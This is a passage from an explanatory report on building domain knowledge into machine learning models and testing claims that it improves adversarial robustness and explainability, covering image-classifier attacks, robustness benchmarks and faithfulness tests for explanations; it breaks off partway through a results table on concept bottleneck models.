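# Building knowledge of language, geometry, physics and biology into machine learning models, and its effect on explainability and adversarial robustness

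## What it means to build knowledge into a learning model

Knowledge encoding means giving a machine learning model facts that people already know, in addition to its training examples. The facts can come from physics (a closed system conserves energy), geometry (a rotated aeroplane is still an aeroplane), biology (certain genes act together in one pathway), grammar or everyday life. The most obvious reason for encoding knowledge is a shortage of examples. Many researchers also claim that it makes models easier to explain and harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a model gets them wrong although a person would not.

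### How training works

Almost all the models discussed in this report are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A network's designers first collect training data, such as photographs of road signs, each with a label naming the sign. They choose an architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections, which determines what functions the network can learn. A learning algorithm then adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. The trained model can then make predictions about new photographs.

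Because nobody in this process defines a stop sign, the model learns whatever features of the photographs correlate with the label. These may be the red color, the lettering, the eight sides, or the kind of street corner where stop signs tend to stand.

### A definition and three questions

*Informed Machine Learning*, a survey by von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), defines the practice precisely enough to test. It calls the practice informed machine learning and sets two conditions. The knowledge must exist before and apart from the training data, and the designers must put it in explicitly, ideally through a clear interface. A network that learns only from simulated data does not qualify, even if its simulator contains a lot of physics, because the data is its only source of information.

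The survey defines knowledge as "validated information about relations between entities in certain contexts". The validation can come from a laboratory experiment or from the shared experience of a profession, as with surgeons' expectation that larger tumours go with more affected lymph nodes. Knowledge in this sense can therefore be approximate or wrong. For example, one of the survey's sample rules classifies any animal that flies and lays eggs as a bird, which wrongly includes butterflies.

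Von Rueden and colleagues sort the field by asking where the knowledge comes from, how people write it down, and where it enters the model. For sources they list the natural sciences, the social sciences (including linguistics), expert experience and everyday knowledge of the world. They found eight common ways of writing it down, and each has a place where researchers most often put it:

| Form of the knowledge | Example | Most frequent place of entry |
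|---|---|---|
| Algebraic equations and inequalities | Water in a lake gets no less dense with depth | Learning algorithm |
| Logic rules | If it flies and lays eggs, it is a bird | Architecture |
| Simulation results | Rendered city streets in varied weather and light | Training data |
| Differential equations | The heat equation | Architecture or learning algorithm |
| Knowledge graphs (facts as entities joined by named relations) | Man – wears – shirt | Architecture |
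| Probabilistic relations | A driver's age bears on appetite for risk | Learning algorithm |
| Invariances | An object stays the same object when it turns | Architecture |
| Human feedback | A user corrects an object's outline with brush strokes | Learning algorithm |

### One fact, four ways in

Take the fact that stop signs are octagonal. A designer who wants a road-sign model to respect it has four options.

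The simplest way to build in knowledge is to add data. A graphics program can render thousands of octagonal stop signs at odd angles, in fog or half behind a tree, and the designer mixes these pictures with the real photographs. The training procedure doesn't change. The added pictures give the octagonal shape more weight in the data, but the colour red may still be an easier cue for the network to learn.

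The designer can instead change the architecture by adding a unit meant to respond to octagons and making the "stop sign" output depend on it. If no other path leads to that output, the network cannot identify a stop sign unless the octagon unit is active. However, training determines whether the unit responds to octagons rather than redness.

A third way in is the loss. Von Rueden and colleagues give the general form, which in slightly simplified notation is:

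total loss = λ₁ · L(f(x), y) + λ₂ · R(f) + λ₃ · K(f(x), x)

Here f(x) is the model's output for photograph x, and y is the correct label. L is the ordinary error against the label, R is a general penalty that discourages complicated functions, and K measures how badly the output breaks the known rule. The designer picks the three λ values, which set how much each term matters. For the stop sign, suppose the model outputs one probability that the object is a stop sign and another that it is an octagon. A natural choice for K is p(stop) × (1 − p(octagon)). If the model gives 0.9 for "stop sign" and 0.2 for "octagon", the penalty is 0.72. If the octagon probability rises to 0.95, the penalty falls to 0.045. Since K does not contain y, the designer can also apply it to unlabelled photographs. However, the network can reduce the penalty without detecting any shape if its octagon output copies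 its stop-sign output.

Finally, the designer can leave the model unchanged and check its answers. For example, a separate program can trace the outline of a road sign. If the model classifies the sign as a stop sign but the program finds a triangle, the system rejects the answer or flags it as suspect. KEMLP, a defence for road-sign recognition, works roughly this way. An attacker has to fool both the model and the program. Users can see why the system rejected an answer, but not why the model gave it.

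Cui, Gao and colleagues, in *Knowledge-augmented Deep Learning and Its Applications*, distinguish the same four levels. They call knowledge in the architecture "hard" because the model's structure imposes it, and the other three routes "soft" because they only push the model towards it. They also name interpretability as a benefit of the architectural route. The octagon unit, for example, gives people a part of the network with a readable name. But a unit named "octagon" does not necessarily detect octagons, so an explanation based on the name may not be faithful to what the output depended on.

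### Where the definition stops

Engineers built knowledge into learning systems long before anyone spoke of informed machine learning, mostly through feature engineering, in which they chose by hand which measurements of the raw data the model would receive. Cui and colleagues give the example of SIFT, a method for describing local patches of an image, whose design drew on biological vision. They call such features an implicit way of encoding knowledge. Von Rueden and colleagues exclude such features from their definition of informed machine learning, arguing that this use of knowledge is too entangled with the choice of model and learning algorithm to treat as a separate source.

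Knowledge that a model picks up in pretraining is the more consequential borderline case. For example, a large language model trained on much of the web can state that stop signs have eight sides. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) counts this implicit knowledge as prior knowledge, alongside equations and logic rules. Such knowledge fails both conditions of von Rueden and colleagues' definition, because it comes from training data and no one put it in explicitly. Their narrower definition is better for testing claims. If everything a model absorbs from text counts as built-in knowledge, we can't distinguish the hypothesis that knowledge makes models more robust from the rival hypothesis that more data does. Some systems meet the narrower definition only in part. KAT, which answers questions about images, combines facts from the public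 database Wikidata with knowledge the language model GPT-3 absorbed in training, and only the Wikidata part is knowledge encoding in the narrow sense.

It is harder to say whether the ordinary convolutional network, for years the standard model for images, counts as knowledge encoding. It slides small filters across the picture and uses the same weights at every position, so a filter that responds to a corner of a sign at the top left responds to the same corner at the bottom right. This builds in the geometric assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. Von Rueden and colleagues cite the convolutional network as an example of knowledge in the architecture, but they also exclude knowledge that is tied to the choice of model.

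One way to decide whether a model has knowledge built in is to ask whether a designer could remove the knowledge and still have a working model. By that test, a convolutional network encodes a small piece of geometry. If each position in the image had its own weights, the network would still run and learn, but without the assumption that the same weights suit every position. Comparing a "knowledge-informed" vision model with a "purely data-driven" convolutional one therefore measures the effect of adding knowledge to a model that already has some. This piece of geometry did not protect against attack. According to Mumuni and Mumuni, adversarial examples were first discovered in AlexNet, which is a convolutional network.

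### From rule-based networks to funded programmes

The idea is older than deep learning. Von Rueden and colleagues trace one strand of it to the 1950s, when meteorologists began to combine measurements with equations of the atmosphere to forecast the weather. The landmark example in neural networks is Towell and Shavlik's knowledge-based artificial neural network, published in 1994. As von Rueden and colleagues summarise the method, the designer starts with a hierarchy of if-then rules and turns each element of a rule into a unit and each dependency into a connection, positive if the rule requires a condition and negative if it requires the condition's absence. The designer then adds extra units for things the rules omit and changes all the weights slightly at random. Ordinary training on data then refines the network and can overwrite the rules.

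In 2017 Karpatne and colleagues grouped work from the natural sciences under the name "theory-guided data science" and stressed that a model's predictions should be consistent with established science as well as with the data. Public funders took an interest soon afterwards, largely with vehicles and weapons systems in mind.

KI Wissen ("AI knowledge"), a German project funded by the federal economics ministry, ran from January 2021 to March 2024. According to Continental's *‘KI Wissen’ Ends With Final Event in Frankfurt* (2024), the car supplier led 15 partners on a budget of more than 25 million euros. They wanted to build traffic regulations, physical principles and social norms into the software of self-driving cars. One strand of the project worked on adding this knowledge to models, a second on extracting readable patterns from trained models, and a third on checking the models' decisions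 against the formalised knowledge. The stated aims include generalisation from little data and stability when the data contain disturbances. The second aim is closer to corruption robustness, the ability to cope with noise, blur and bad weather, than to resistance against an attacker. Continental lists 17 patent filings as tangible results, 13 of them its own, but patent filings are not evidence of either kind of robustness. *KI Wissen*, the project page of research partner fortiss, also describes work on separating shape, colour and orientation inside a model so that people can interpret it.

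The American counterpart, ANSR, explicitly addresses attackers. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, opened the programme in June 2022 to fund neuro-symbolic systems, which combine neural networks with reasoning over explicit symbols such as rules. The call for proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), defines a trustworthy system as one that is robust to "domain-informed and adversarial perturbations", is supported by a body of evidence about safety and risk, and behaves predictably with respect to a specification. DARPA argues that learned models lack transparency and break under attack, while hand-written rules permit formal analysis but cope badly with noisy sensors and unforeseen situations. Its example of a rule-based system is Cyc, a knowledge base with tens of millions of rules that still falls short on many real tasks. DARPA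 hypothesises that several weaknesses of machine learning come from the inability to take in background knowledge, so a hybrid should infer more robustly and generalise better.

DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the research teams in September. The original call gave little evidence that the approach would improve adversarial robustness. In it, DARPA cites a learned controller, written as a short readable program, that avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment. It also cites a system that used symbolic reasoning to correct a network's estimates of how objects lie in a scene, with accuracy 30 to 40% above the baseline in several cases. As DARPA describes them, neither involved an attacker. The call also cites theoretical work suggesting that some vulnerability to adversarial examples is fundamental, which is hard to reconcile with the hope that background knowledge will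 eliminate it.

### The claim and its scorecard

Mumuni and Mumuni state the general claim about as strongly as anyone has. After surveying models with built-in knowledge and models that imitate the brain, they conclude that these achieve "better explainability, higher adversarial robustness and data-efficient learning". They argue that conventional defences cannot detect absurd predictions, whereas a system with domain knowledge can reject a scene that contains both a bus and a toothbrush. They also argue that the usual heatmaps show which part of an image mattered but not why, and that a logic rule gives the reason.

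Their own summary table gives much less support to the combined claim than that conclusion suggests. It covers 28 knowledge-informed methods (the brain-inspired ones are not in it) and marks each for explainability, adversarial robustness and the ability to learn from few or no examples. Sixteen carry a tick for explainability and seven for adversarial robustness. Only four carry both:

- RPC, which recognises objects from their parts
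- LOGICDEF, which checks scenes against logic rules and a knowledge graph
- ExCAR, which learns logical rules with probabilities attached
- S-AL, which uses an ontology, a formal hierarchy of categories

The three methods built on physics or mathematical equations have no tick for either explainability or adversarial robustness. Beside one of them, Mumuni and Mumuni note that such methods usually improve general robustness but not adversarial robustness. A cross could mean that a method failed a test or that nobody ran one, so the count does not refute the claim. It does suggest that the two benefits seldom occur together, or at least that few researchers have looked for both in the same model.

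The table also reports changes in accuracy, from small losses to a gain of 55% for LOGICDEF. Mumuni and Mumuni warn against ranking the methods by these changes, because the tests used different datasets and settings and the tasks differ in difficulty. The baselines also vary, with some gains measured against a model without the added knowledge and others against an earlier knowledge-informed model. Even when the baseline is the same model without the knowledge, a gain could come from the extra structure rather than the content of the knowledge. Separating the two requires a scrambled-knowledge control, a model with the same amount of added structure but shuffled or random content.

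## Adversarial robustness and how a claim to it is tested

A scrambled-knowledge control can show whether the content of the knowledge caused a gain in robustness, but only if the gain has been measured correctly. Measurements of adversarial robustness are often wrong. Researchers have repeatedly published defences that looked strong but then failed against a better attack.

### What the term means

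A claim of robustness only makes sense relative to a threat model, which is a statement of what the attacker knows, what they may change and by how much. The most common one for images is simple. A digital picture is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, each giving the brightness of one colour at one point, and the attacker may change every number by at most ε (epsilon). A classifier f is robust on a picture x with correct label y if

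f(x + δ) = y for every change δ in which no single number moves by more than ε

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that meet this condition. For CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as "truck" and "frog", the usual limit is ε = 8/255. Image files normally store 256 levels of brightness, so the attacker can change each value by up to eight levels, which people barely notice.

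Researchers call this an ℓ∞ limit because it restricts the largest single change. An ℓ2 limit restricts the size of the whole change, measured as a straight-line distance. With an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, an attacker could change every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by about 2.3 levels, or a few values by much more. Neither limit describes a sticker on a stop sign or a synonym swapped into a sentence, so those attacks need their own threat models.

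Corruption robustness measures average rather than worst-case performance. The tester applies fog, blur, noise and similar effects from a fixed list and counts the correct answers. *RobustBench*, a public benchmark of defended image classifiers by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, reports that an undefended network classifies 94.78% of unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, 73.46% of corrupted ones and 0% of attacked ones. Networks trained to resist attacks can also do worse than an undefended one on a particular corruption. Under the heaviest fog, three networks with adversarial training scored between 22.0% and 38.8%, while the undefended network scored 74.4%, although Croce and colleagues add that such training helps on average across all the corruptions.

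Coping with new kinds of data, such as sketches or another country's road signs, is also distinct from adversarial robustness, because there is no attacker and no limit on how far the new inputs differ from the old ones.

### Why tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows why an attack does much more damage than noise. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Suppose the classifier multiplies each number by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and answers "truck" if the total is positive and "frog" if negative.

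To lower the score, an attacker subtracts 8/255 from every input with a positive weight and adds 8/255 to every input with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 changes together lower it by about 0.96 (ignoring the limits of the brightness scale).

If a coin flip decides the direction of each change, most of the effects cancel out, and the typical total grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. Since √3,072 is about 55, the score typically moves by 55 × 0.0003, or about 0.017. To match the attacker, random noise would have to move each value by about 1.74, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. A test with random noise therefore gives almost no information about resistance to attack.

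### How attackers search for the worst change

With a linear classifier, the attacker can find the best change directly from the weights. In a neural network, the effect of each input depends on all the others, so the attacker computes a gradient, a list of slopes showing how the loss would change if each input rose slightly. The attacker uses the gradient to change the picture while keeping the weights fixed, whereas training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights.

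The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015), takes a single step:

attacked picture = x + ε · sign(gradient of the loss at x)

Against the linear classifier this is the best possible attack. Against a network it often isn't, because the slopes change along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps:

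1. Start from the picture, usually with a small random change added.
2. Compute the gradient and move every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original or left the brightness scale.
4. Repeat from step 2.

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses a typical current protocol. It tests with FGSM, PGD with 20 and 100 steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack (which uses a different loss) and AutoAttack, mostly with ε = 8/255 and a step size of ε/10. Ten such steps can move a pixel from its original value to the limit, so even 20-step PGD has some steps left to change direction.

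Croce and Hein released AutoAttack in 2020 so that testers would not have to tune an attack themselves, or be tempted to tune it badly. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square patches and keeps those that help the attack, without using gradients.

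The choice of attack noticeably changes the measured accuracy. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 50 pictures, one defended network had an accuracy of 58% under a simple PGD attack, and AutoAttack's two PGD variants lowered this to 52%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares AutoAttack with 100-step PGD on ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes. For eleven defended networks in its tables, accuracy is 2.3 to 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD.

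### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

All the gradient-based attacks fail without informative slopes. Suppose a defence rounds every brightness value to one of eight levels before it reaches the network. A tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the slope is zero and FGSM has no direction to follow. The harmful changes still exist, but the attack can no longer find them. This effect is called gradient masking, and it can happen even when nobody intends to deceive.

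An attacker who knows about the rounding can get past it by running the real defence forwards but computing the slopes as if the rounding step did nothing. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this trick, among others, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference. Each was said to be robust against an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but none offered a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

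After that, researchers who proposed defences began to include adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defence, in their own papers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), by Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, re-tested thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke them all, although most had already been tested with adaptive attacks. The thirteen were chosen to illustrate a variety of strategies, so the result does not estimate how many defences fail, but it does show that researchers often miss attacks that break their own defences.

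AutoAttack catches many of these failures. *RobustBench* cites a large study in which AutoAttack found lower robustness than the original papers had reported in almost every case, and the benchmark's CIFAR-10 leaderboard now lists four published defences with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. However, AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks and can also overestimate robustness. One example on RobustBench is relevant to knowledge encoding because its design draws on the mathematics of stable physical systems. It adds a component to an existing defended network, and the component's internal state should settle back to equilibrium after a small disturbance. Under AutoAttack, the new network had a robust accuracy of 71.28%, compared with 66.56% for the original. When attackers also tested it on adversarial examples crafted against the original network, its robust accuracy fell to 64.20%, below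 the original's.

To limit such surprises, Croce and colleagues only accept defences that generally have non-zero gradients, use no randomness when making a prediction and don't run an optimisation loop while predicting. These rules would exclude some knowledge-based defences, such as one that searches for the set of labels that best satisfies a list of logic rules. Such a defence may still work, but a standard AutoAttack score isn't sufficient evidence that it does. It needs to be tested with an attack that goes through the search procedure or around it.

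### Adversarial training and guarantees

The most successful practical defence contains no special knowledge about the objects in the pictures. In adversarial training, the training procedure attacks each batch of pictures, usually with PGD, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked versions:

choose the weights that minimise the average of [the largest loss the attacker can cause within ε]

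The inner attack makes training take several times more computation, and the finished model is usually less accurate on unmodified pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models with undefended ones. Among models with a published figure for exactly the same architecture without the defence, accuracy on unmodified pictures was on average 4.0 to 14.0 percentage points lower, depending on the dataset and the attack limit. The undefended figures came from earlier publications, so other differences in training may account for part of the gap.

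Mumuni and Mumuni object that adversarial training protects a model only against the attacks it was trained on, and they see this as a reason to turn to prior knowledge. They are right that the protection is narrow, but that doesn't mean prior knowledge protects more broadly. To show that it does, researchers have to test knowledge-informed models against the same attacks.

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is robust, because a stronger attack might succeed. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy. Certified robustness provides a lower bound. In the linear example, no permitted change can move the score by more than about 0.96, so every truck that scores above that is provably safe.

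One method for certifying a network treats each input as a range from x − ε to x + ε and computes, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for any other, no attack that changes each input by at most ε can succeed. The ranges tend to widen with each layer, so the method often cannot certify pictures that are safe. Another method, randomised smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. A larger majority guarantees that the result will withstand a larger change to the picture, up to a small chance of statistical error.

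RobustBench lists one model with a guarantee, a small network that is provably robust on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 pictures. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures. But the network classifies only 44.73% of unmodified pictures correctly.

### The yardstick in 2026

The best robust accuracies in RobustBench's spring 2026 tables, with the undefended reference models beside them, are:

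| Test and limit | Model | Unmodified pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Undefended | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Best defended | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Undefended | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | Best defended | 78.62% | 59.68% |

The defended ImageNet model is more accurate than the undefended one even on unmodified images because its architecture is different and much larger. A convolutional network trained with 300 million synthetic images and no added rules holds the CIFAR-10 record, so scale is an obvious alternative explanation for progress.

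RobustBench's tables have changed little, and Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model in them dates from 2024. Two higher figures come from the models' own developers. Wu, Song and colleagues report 74.97% on CIFAR-10 in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, and *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet, using a billion-parameter model and a billion images. Both evaluations used AutoAttack, but neither model appears in RobustBench's tables. Given the record of self-evaluation, the listed figures are safer to rely on.

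If a paper claimed 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a small network with one added rule, the result would beat the listed record by 16 points, most likely because the attack used to test it was weak. Road signs, medical scans and text have no comparable record, so the natural comparison is a model adversarially trained on the same data.

### Checks for a claim of robustness

The failures above suggest six things to look for:

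- The researchers state the threat model and let the attacker know the whole system, including its rules and any separate checking program.
- They use AutoAttack or something equally strong, plus an adaptive attack that targets the encoded knowledge.
- The results show no sign of gradient masking. Many-step attacks should do at least as much damage as FGSM, attacks without gradients should not beat attacks with them, and accuracy should fall to about zero as ε becomes very large.
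- The comparison model has the same architecture and training, including any adversarial training, but no encoded knowledge. A scrambled-knowledge control is better still.
- They report accuracy on unmodified inputs. If the system can reject an input, wrongly rejected ones count as errors.
- The gain is larger than the differences between repeated training runs.

Few papers pass all six tests. If a paper fails the second or third, the robustness it claims may not exist. If it fails the fourth, the robustness may exist but have nothing to do with the knowledge built into the model.

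### From knowledge to robustness

The case for expecting knowledge to help at all rests on three premises:

1. Attacks work because models rely on features that predict the label but that people do not use.
2. Encoding knowledge stops the model from relying on those features.
3. The attacker cannot satisfy, avoid or corrupt the encoded knowledge.

A defence that only checks a finished model's answers does not change the model's features, so it does not need the first two and depends entirely on the third.

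The best evidence for the first premise comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They call a feature non-robust if it correlates with the label on ordinary data but an attacker can reverse the correlation with a small change. To test whether attacks exploit such features, they took each CIFAR-10 training picture, say of a dog, and attacked it until a standard network classified it as something else, such as a cat. They then labelled the picture "cat", although a person would still see a dog, and trained a new network from scratch on only these relabelled pictures.

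The new network was right on about 63% of ordinary, correctly labelled test pictures, where guessing would give 10%. In a harsher version, all dogs got one wrong label, all cats got another, and so on, so that a network relying on the visible animal would learn the wrong answers. Accuracy was still about 44%. The attacks must have added something that really is associated with cats, even though people can't see it.

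This shows that some predictive features are invisible to people and that attacks can exploit them, but not that all attacks do. In a published response to the paper, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples that fooled a network but from which a new network learned nothing useful about the classes. Li and colleagues, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), found that non-robust features are much less useful to models that learn without labels. Ilyas and colleagues had also reported that ordinary training on pictures stripped of non-robust features gives some robustness, but Li and colleagues found that most of it disappeared under AutoAttack.

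Two other accounts don't rely on non-robust features. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed many small effects adding up, as in the linear example. If a classifier has a reliable octagon detector that adds 0.5 to the "stop sign" score, but also has 3,072 leftover weights of size 0.01 that predict nothing, the attacker can still lower that score by 0.96, more than the detector adds.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) instead linked adversarial examples to ordinary errors on noisy pictures. If noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value causes errors on 1% of a picture's noisy copies, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the nearest error is only 0.23 away from the original picture, while a typical noisy copy is about 5.5 away. On this account, a model's nearest error is far away only if the model makes almost no errors under noise, whatever features it uses.

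The first premise is therefore partly true. Non-robust features explain some adversarial examples, probably many, but a model that used only the features people use could still be easy to attack. This limits how much built-in knowledge can improve robustness by changing a model's features, even if the second premise holds.

The second premise is especially doubtful for soft methods, since they leave cues such as redness available. Even with a hard constraint, the octagon unit gets its information from the same pixels and may have non-robust features, in which case the attacker can target that unit. Encoded geometry is also limited because a guarantee about rotated pictures doesn't cover an attacker who only changes brightness values.

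On the third premise, an attacker may not need to break the rule. Suppose the stop-sign penalty, p(stop) × (1 − p(octagon)), is used to check the model's answers, and an attacker makes the model miss a real stop sign. If p(stop) falls from 0.9 to 0.05 while p(octagon) stays at 0.95, the penalty drops from 0.045 to 0.0025, so the wrong answer passes the check more easily than the right one did. The rule can catch false stop signs but not missed ones, which are more dangerous on the road.

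Adding the converse rule, that an octagonal sign is a stop sign, closes this gap. The attacker then has to satisfy both rules by suppressing the octagon output as well. An adaptive attack does this by maximising

error against the correct label − μ × penalty for broken rules

where μ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying consistent. Each extra rule makes the search harder only if the detectors behind the rules fail in different ways. If they are similar networks looking at the same photograph, one small change may well fool them all. And where a system looks up its facts in a public database that anyone can edit, as KAT does with Wikidata, the attacker can leave the photograph alone and change the facts.

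## Explainability and how an explanation is tested

Explainability has no agreed definition, whereas researchers broadly agree on what adversarial robustness means, even if they often measure it badly. A bad explanation is also harder to expose than a bad defence, because nobody has a list of correct explanations to compare it with.

### What the terms mean

Many authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms, while others distinguish them in different ways. Beckh, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Machine Learning with Prior Knowledge*, call a model interpretable if people can understand it directly, as with a small decision tree, and explainable if they need a separate method to understand it. Melchior (2022), in *Incorporating Domain Knowledge for Learning Interpretable Features*, follows a convention in which an interpretation translates an abstract idea,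 such as a predicted class, into terms people understand, and an explanation lists the features behind a particular decision. Mumuni and Mumuni associate explainability with models that explicitly describe the source of their decisions. The term "explainability" may therefore mean different things in different surveys.

The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations is more useful for testing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose a designer adds a text generator to a road-sign model and trains the generator on explanations that people wrote. For a stop sign, the generator will probably produce "a red octagon with the word STOP", even if the model responded to the street corner. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that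 a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on it to decide whether a defendant is likely to reoffend.

People's opinions of an explanation therefore measure only its plausibility. Evidence that explanations help users doesn't prove that they are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the better-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against scoring explanations by how well they match the reasons a person would give, because a faithful explanation of a mistake should show the faulty reasoning.

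They don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out. They propose measuring how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

### Heatmaps and readable models

The most familiar explanations of image models are heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affected the output. They are computed after training, without changing the model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one meant to show the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute". The two look almost the same, which supports Mumuni and Mumuni's complaint that heatmaps show which parts of a picture affected the output but not why.

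Another approach is to train a simple model to imitate the complicated one, then inspect the simple model for an explanation. Rudin objects that the simple model can reach the same answers using different information. Age and criminal history correlate with race in American crime data, so a simple model that uses race could closely match the predictions of a system that never uses it. A defendant would then be told that a decision was based on race when the system had used other information.

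Rudin recommends using models that people can read in the first place. She describes them as models whose form is restricted so that it is useful to someone or obeys what is known about the domain, such as a physical constraint or the rule that a risk never falls as a certain measurement rises. Encoding domain knowledge can therefore be part of making a model readable. Readable models don't have to be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful columns. Rudin reports that three if-then rules about age and past crimes predict rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial system that uses more than 130 factors. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recounts her proposal that nobody should use an unreadable model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives unless they can prove that no readable model is similarly accurate.

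Jacovi and Goldberg accept the aim but warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. Their example is attention, the numbers inside language models that determine how much each word contributes to the next step of the calculation. Researchers had treated these numbers as built-in explanations, but later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful.

### Tests of faithfulness

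The most direct test of an explanation is to change the supposed reason and see whether the output changes. If a heatmap marks the lettering on a stop sign as decisive, a tester can blank out the lettering and check whether the stop-sign probability falls, then blank out an area marked as irrelevant and check whether the probability stays about the same. This method, called erasure, can mislead. A sign with a grey rectangle on it may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output could change simply because the picture is strange.

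If a model has a named part, a tester can change that part alone, for example by setting the "octagon" unit to zero. If the stop-sign output doesn't change, the unit didn't affect that answer. This test doesn't show whether the unit detects octagons. A unit that responds to red would give the same result, because the tester overwrites its value before the rest of the network uses it. To find out what the unit detects, the tester has to vary the picture, for instance with red circles and blue octagons.

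Testers can also replace the trained weights with random numbers. This removes everything the network has learned about road signs, so an explanation of what it learned should change. Rudin notes that heatmaps tend to highlight edges. A method that only highlighted edges would fail this test, because it would draw much the same map for the trained and the random network.

Another check is to retrain the model from a different random start and compare the explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, different explanations for identical predictions count against the explanation method. The assumption is questionable, since one network could recognise stop signs by shape and another by lettering. But an explanation meant to reveal something about road signs,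 or about the biology of a disease, shouldn't depend on the random start. Explanations from networks wired according to gene pathways are known to have this problem.

The scrambled-knowledge control can also test explanations. If a model whose part names stand for random properties is as accurate as one with the real knowledge, and its explanations look as tidy, then neither accuracy nor tidiness is evidence that the real knowledge explains anything.

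### From knowledge to explainability

The argument that built-in knowledge makes a model explainable needs three premises:

1. The encoded parts of the model have meanings that people know.
2. They keep those meanings after training.
3. The output depends on those parts and has no route around them.

Beckh and colleagues mostly argue for the first. In their view, the added knowledge is itself interpretable and makes the whole system more interpretable. One of their examples is a biological network in which each unit, which would otherwise have no meaning, stands for a gene or a gene function. Another is a film recommender that has to follow paths through a knowledge graph, so the path from a viewer to a film is also the reason for recommending it.

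Names alone don't make a model readable, however. Beckh and colleagues point out that even a decision tree becomes hard to understand when it is large, and a network with thousands of named genes has the same problem. Some knowledge doesn't provide any named parts. For example, a rule that energy stays constant restricts a model's outputs, but there may be no unit to inspect.

The other two premises concern the trained model, so a description of its design can't establish them. For example, a model that uses logic rules can satisfy every rule with concepts that don't mean what their names suggest. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

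### Concept bottleneck models

Concept bottleneck models are a good test of the argument because their designers built them to meet all three premises. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues split a network into two parts in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The first part scores the picture on each concept in a list that people wrote, and the second predicts the label from those scores alone.

Suppose a small model separates red-winged blackbirds from crows using two concepts, each with a score between 0 and 1:

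score = 4 × (red shoulder patch) − 3 × (large body)

A positive score means "blackbird" and a negative one "crow". In a photograph of a male blackbird, the red patch is in shadow, so the model assigns only 0.1 to the patch and 0.3 to a large body. The total is 0.4 − 0.9 = −0.5, and the model classifies the bird as a crow. A birdwatcher who can make out the patch changes the 0.1 to 1. The total becomes 4 − 0.9 = 3.1, which means "blackbird". The correction also explains the error, because the model would have predicted the right bird if it had detected the patch.

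Koh and colleagues tested real versions on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes such as wing colour, and on 36,369 knee X-rays, with ten concepts that radiologists use to grade arthritis. They trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of an already finished concept predictor. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

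label error + λ × concept error

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Their results for the birds were:

| Training | Wrong species | Wrong attributes, on average |
|---|---|---|
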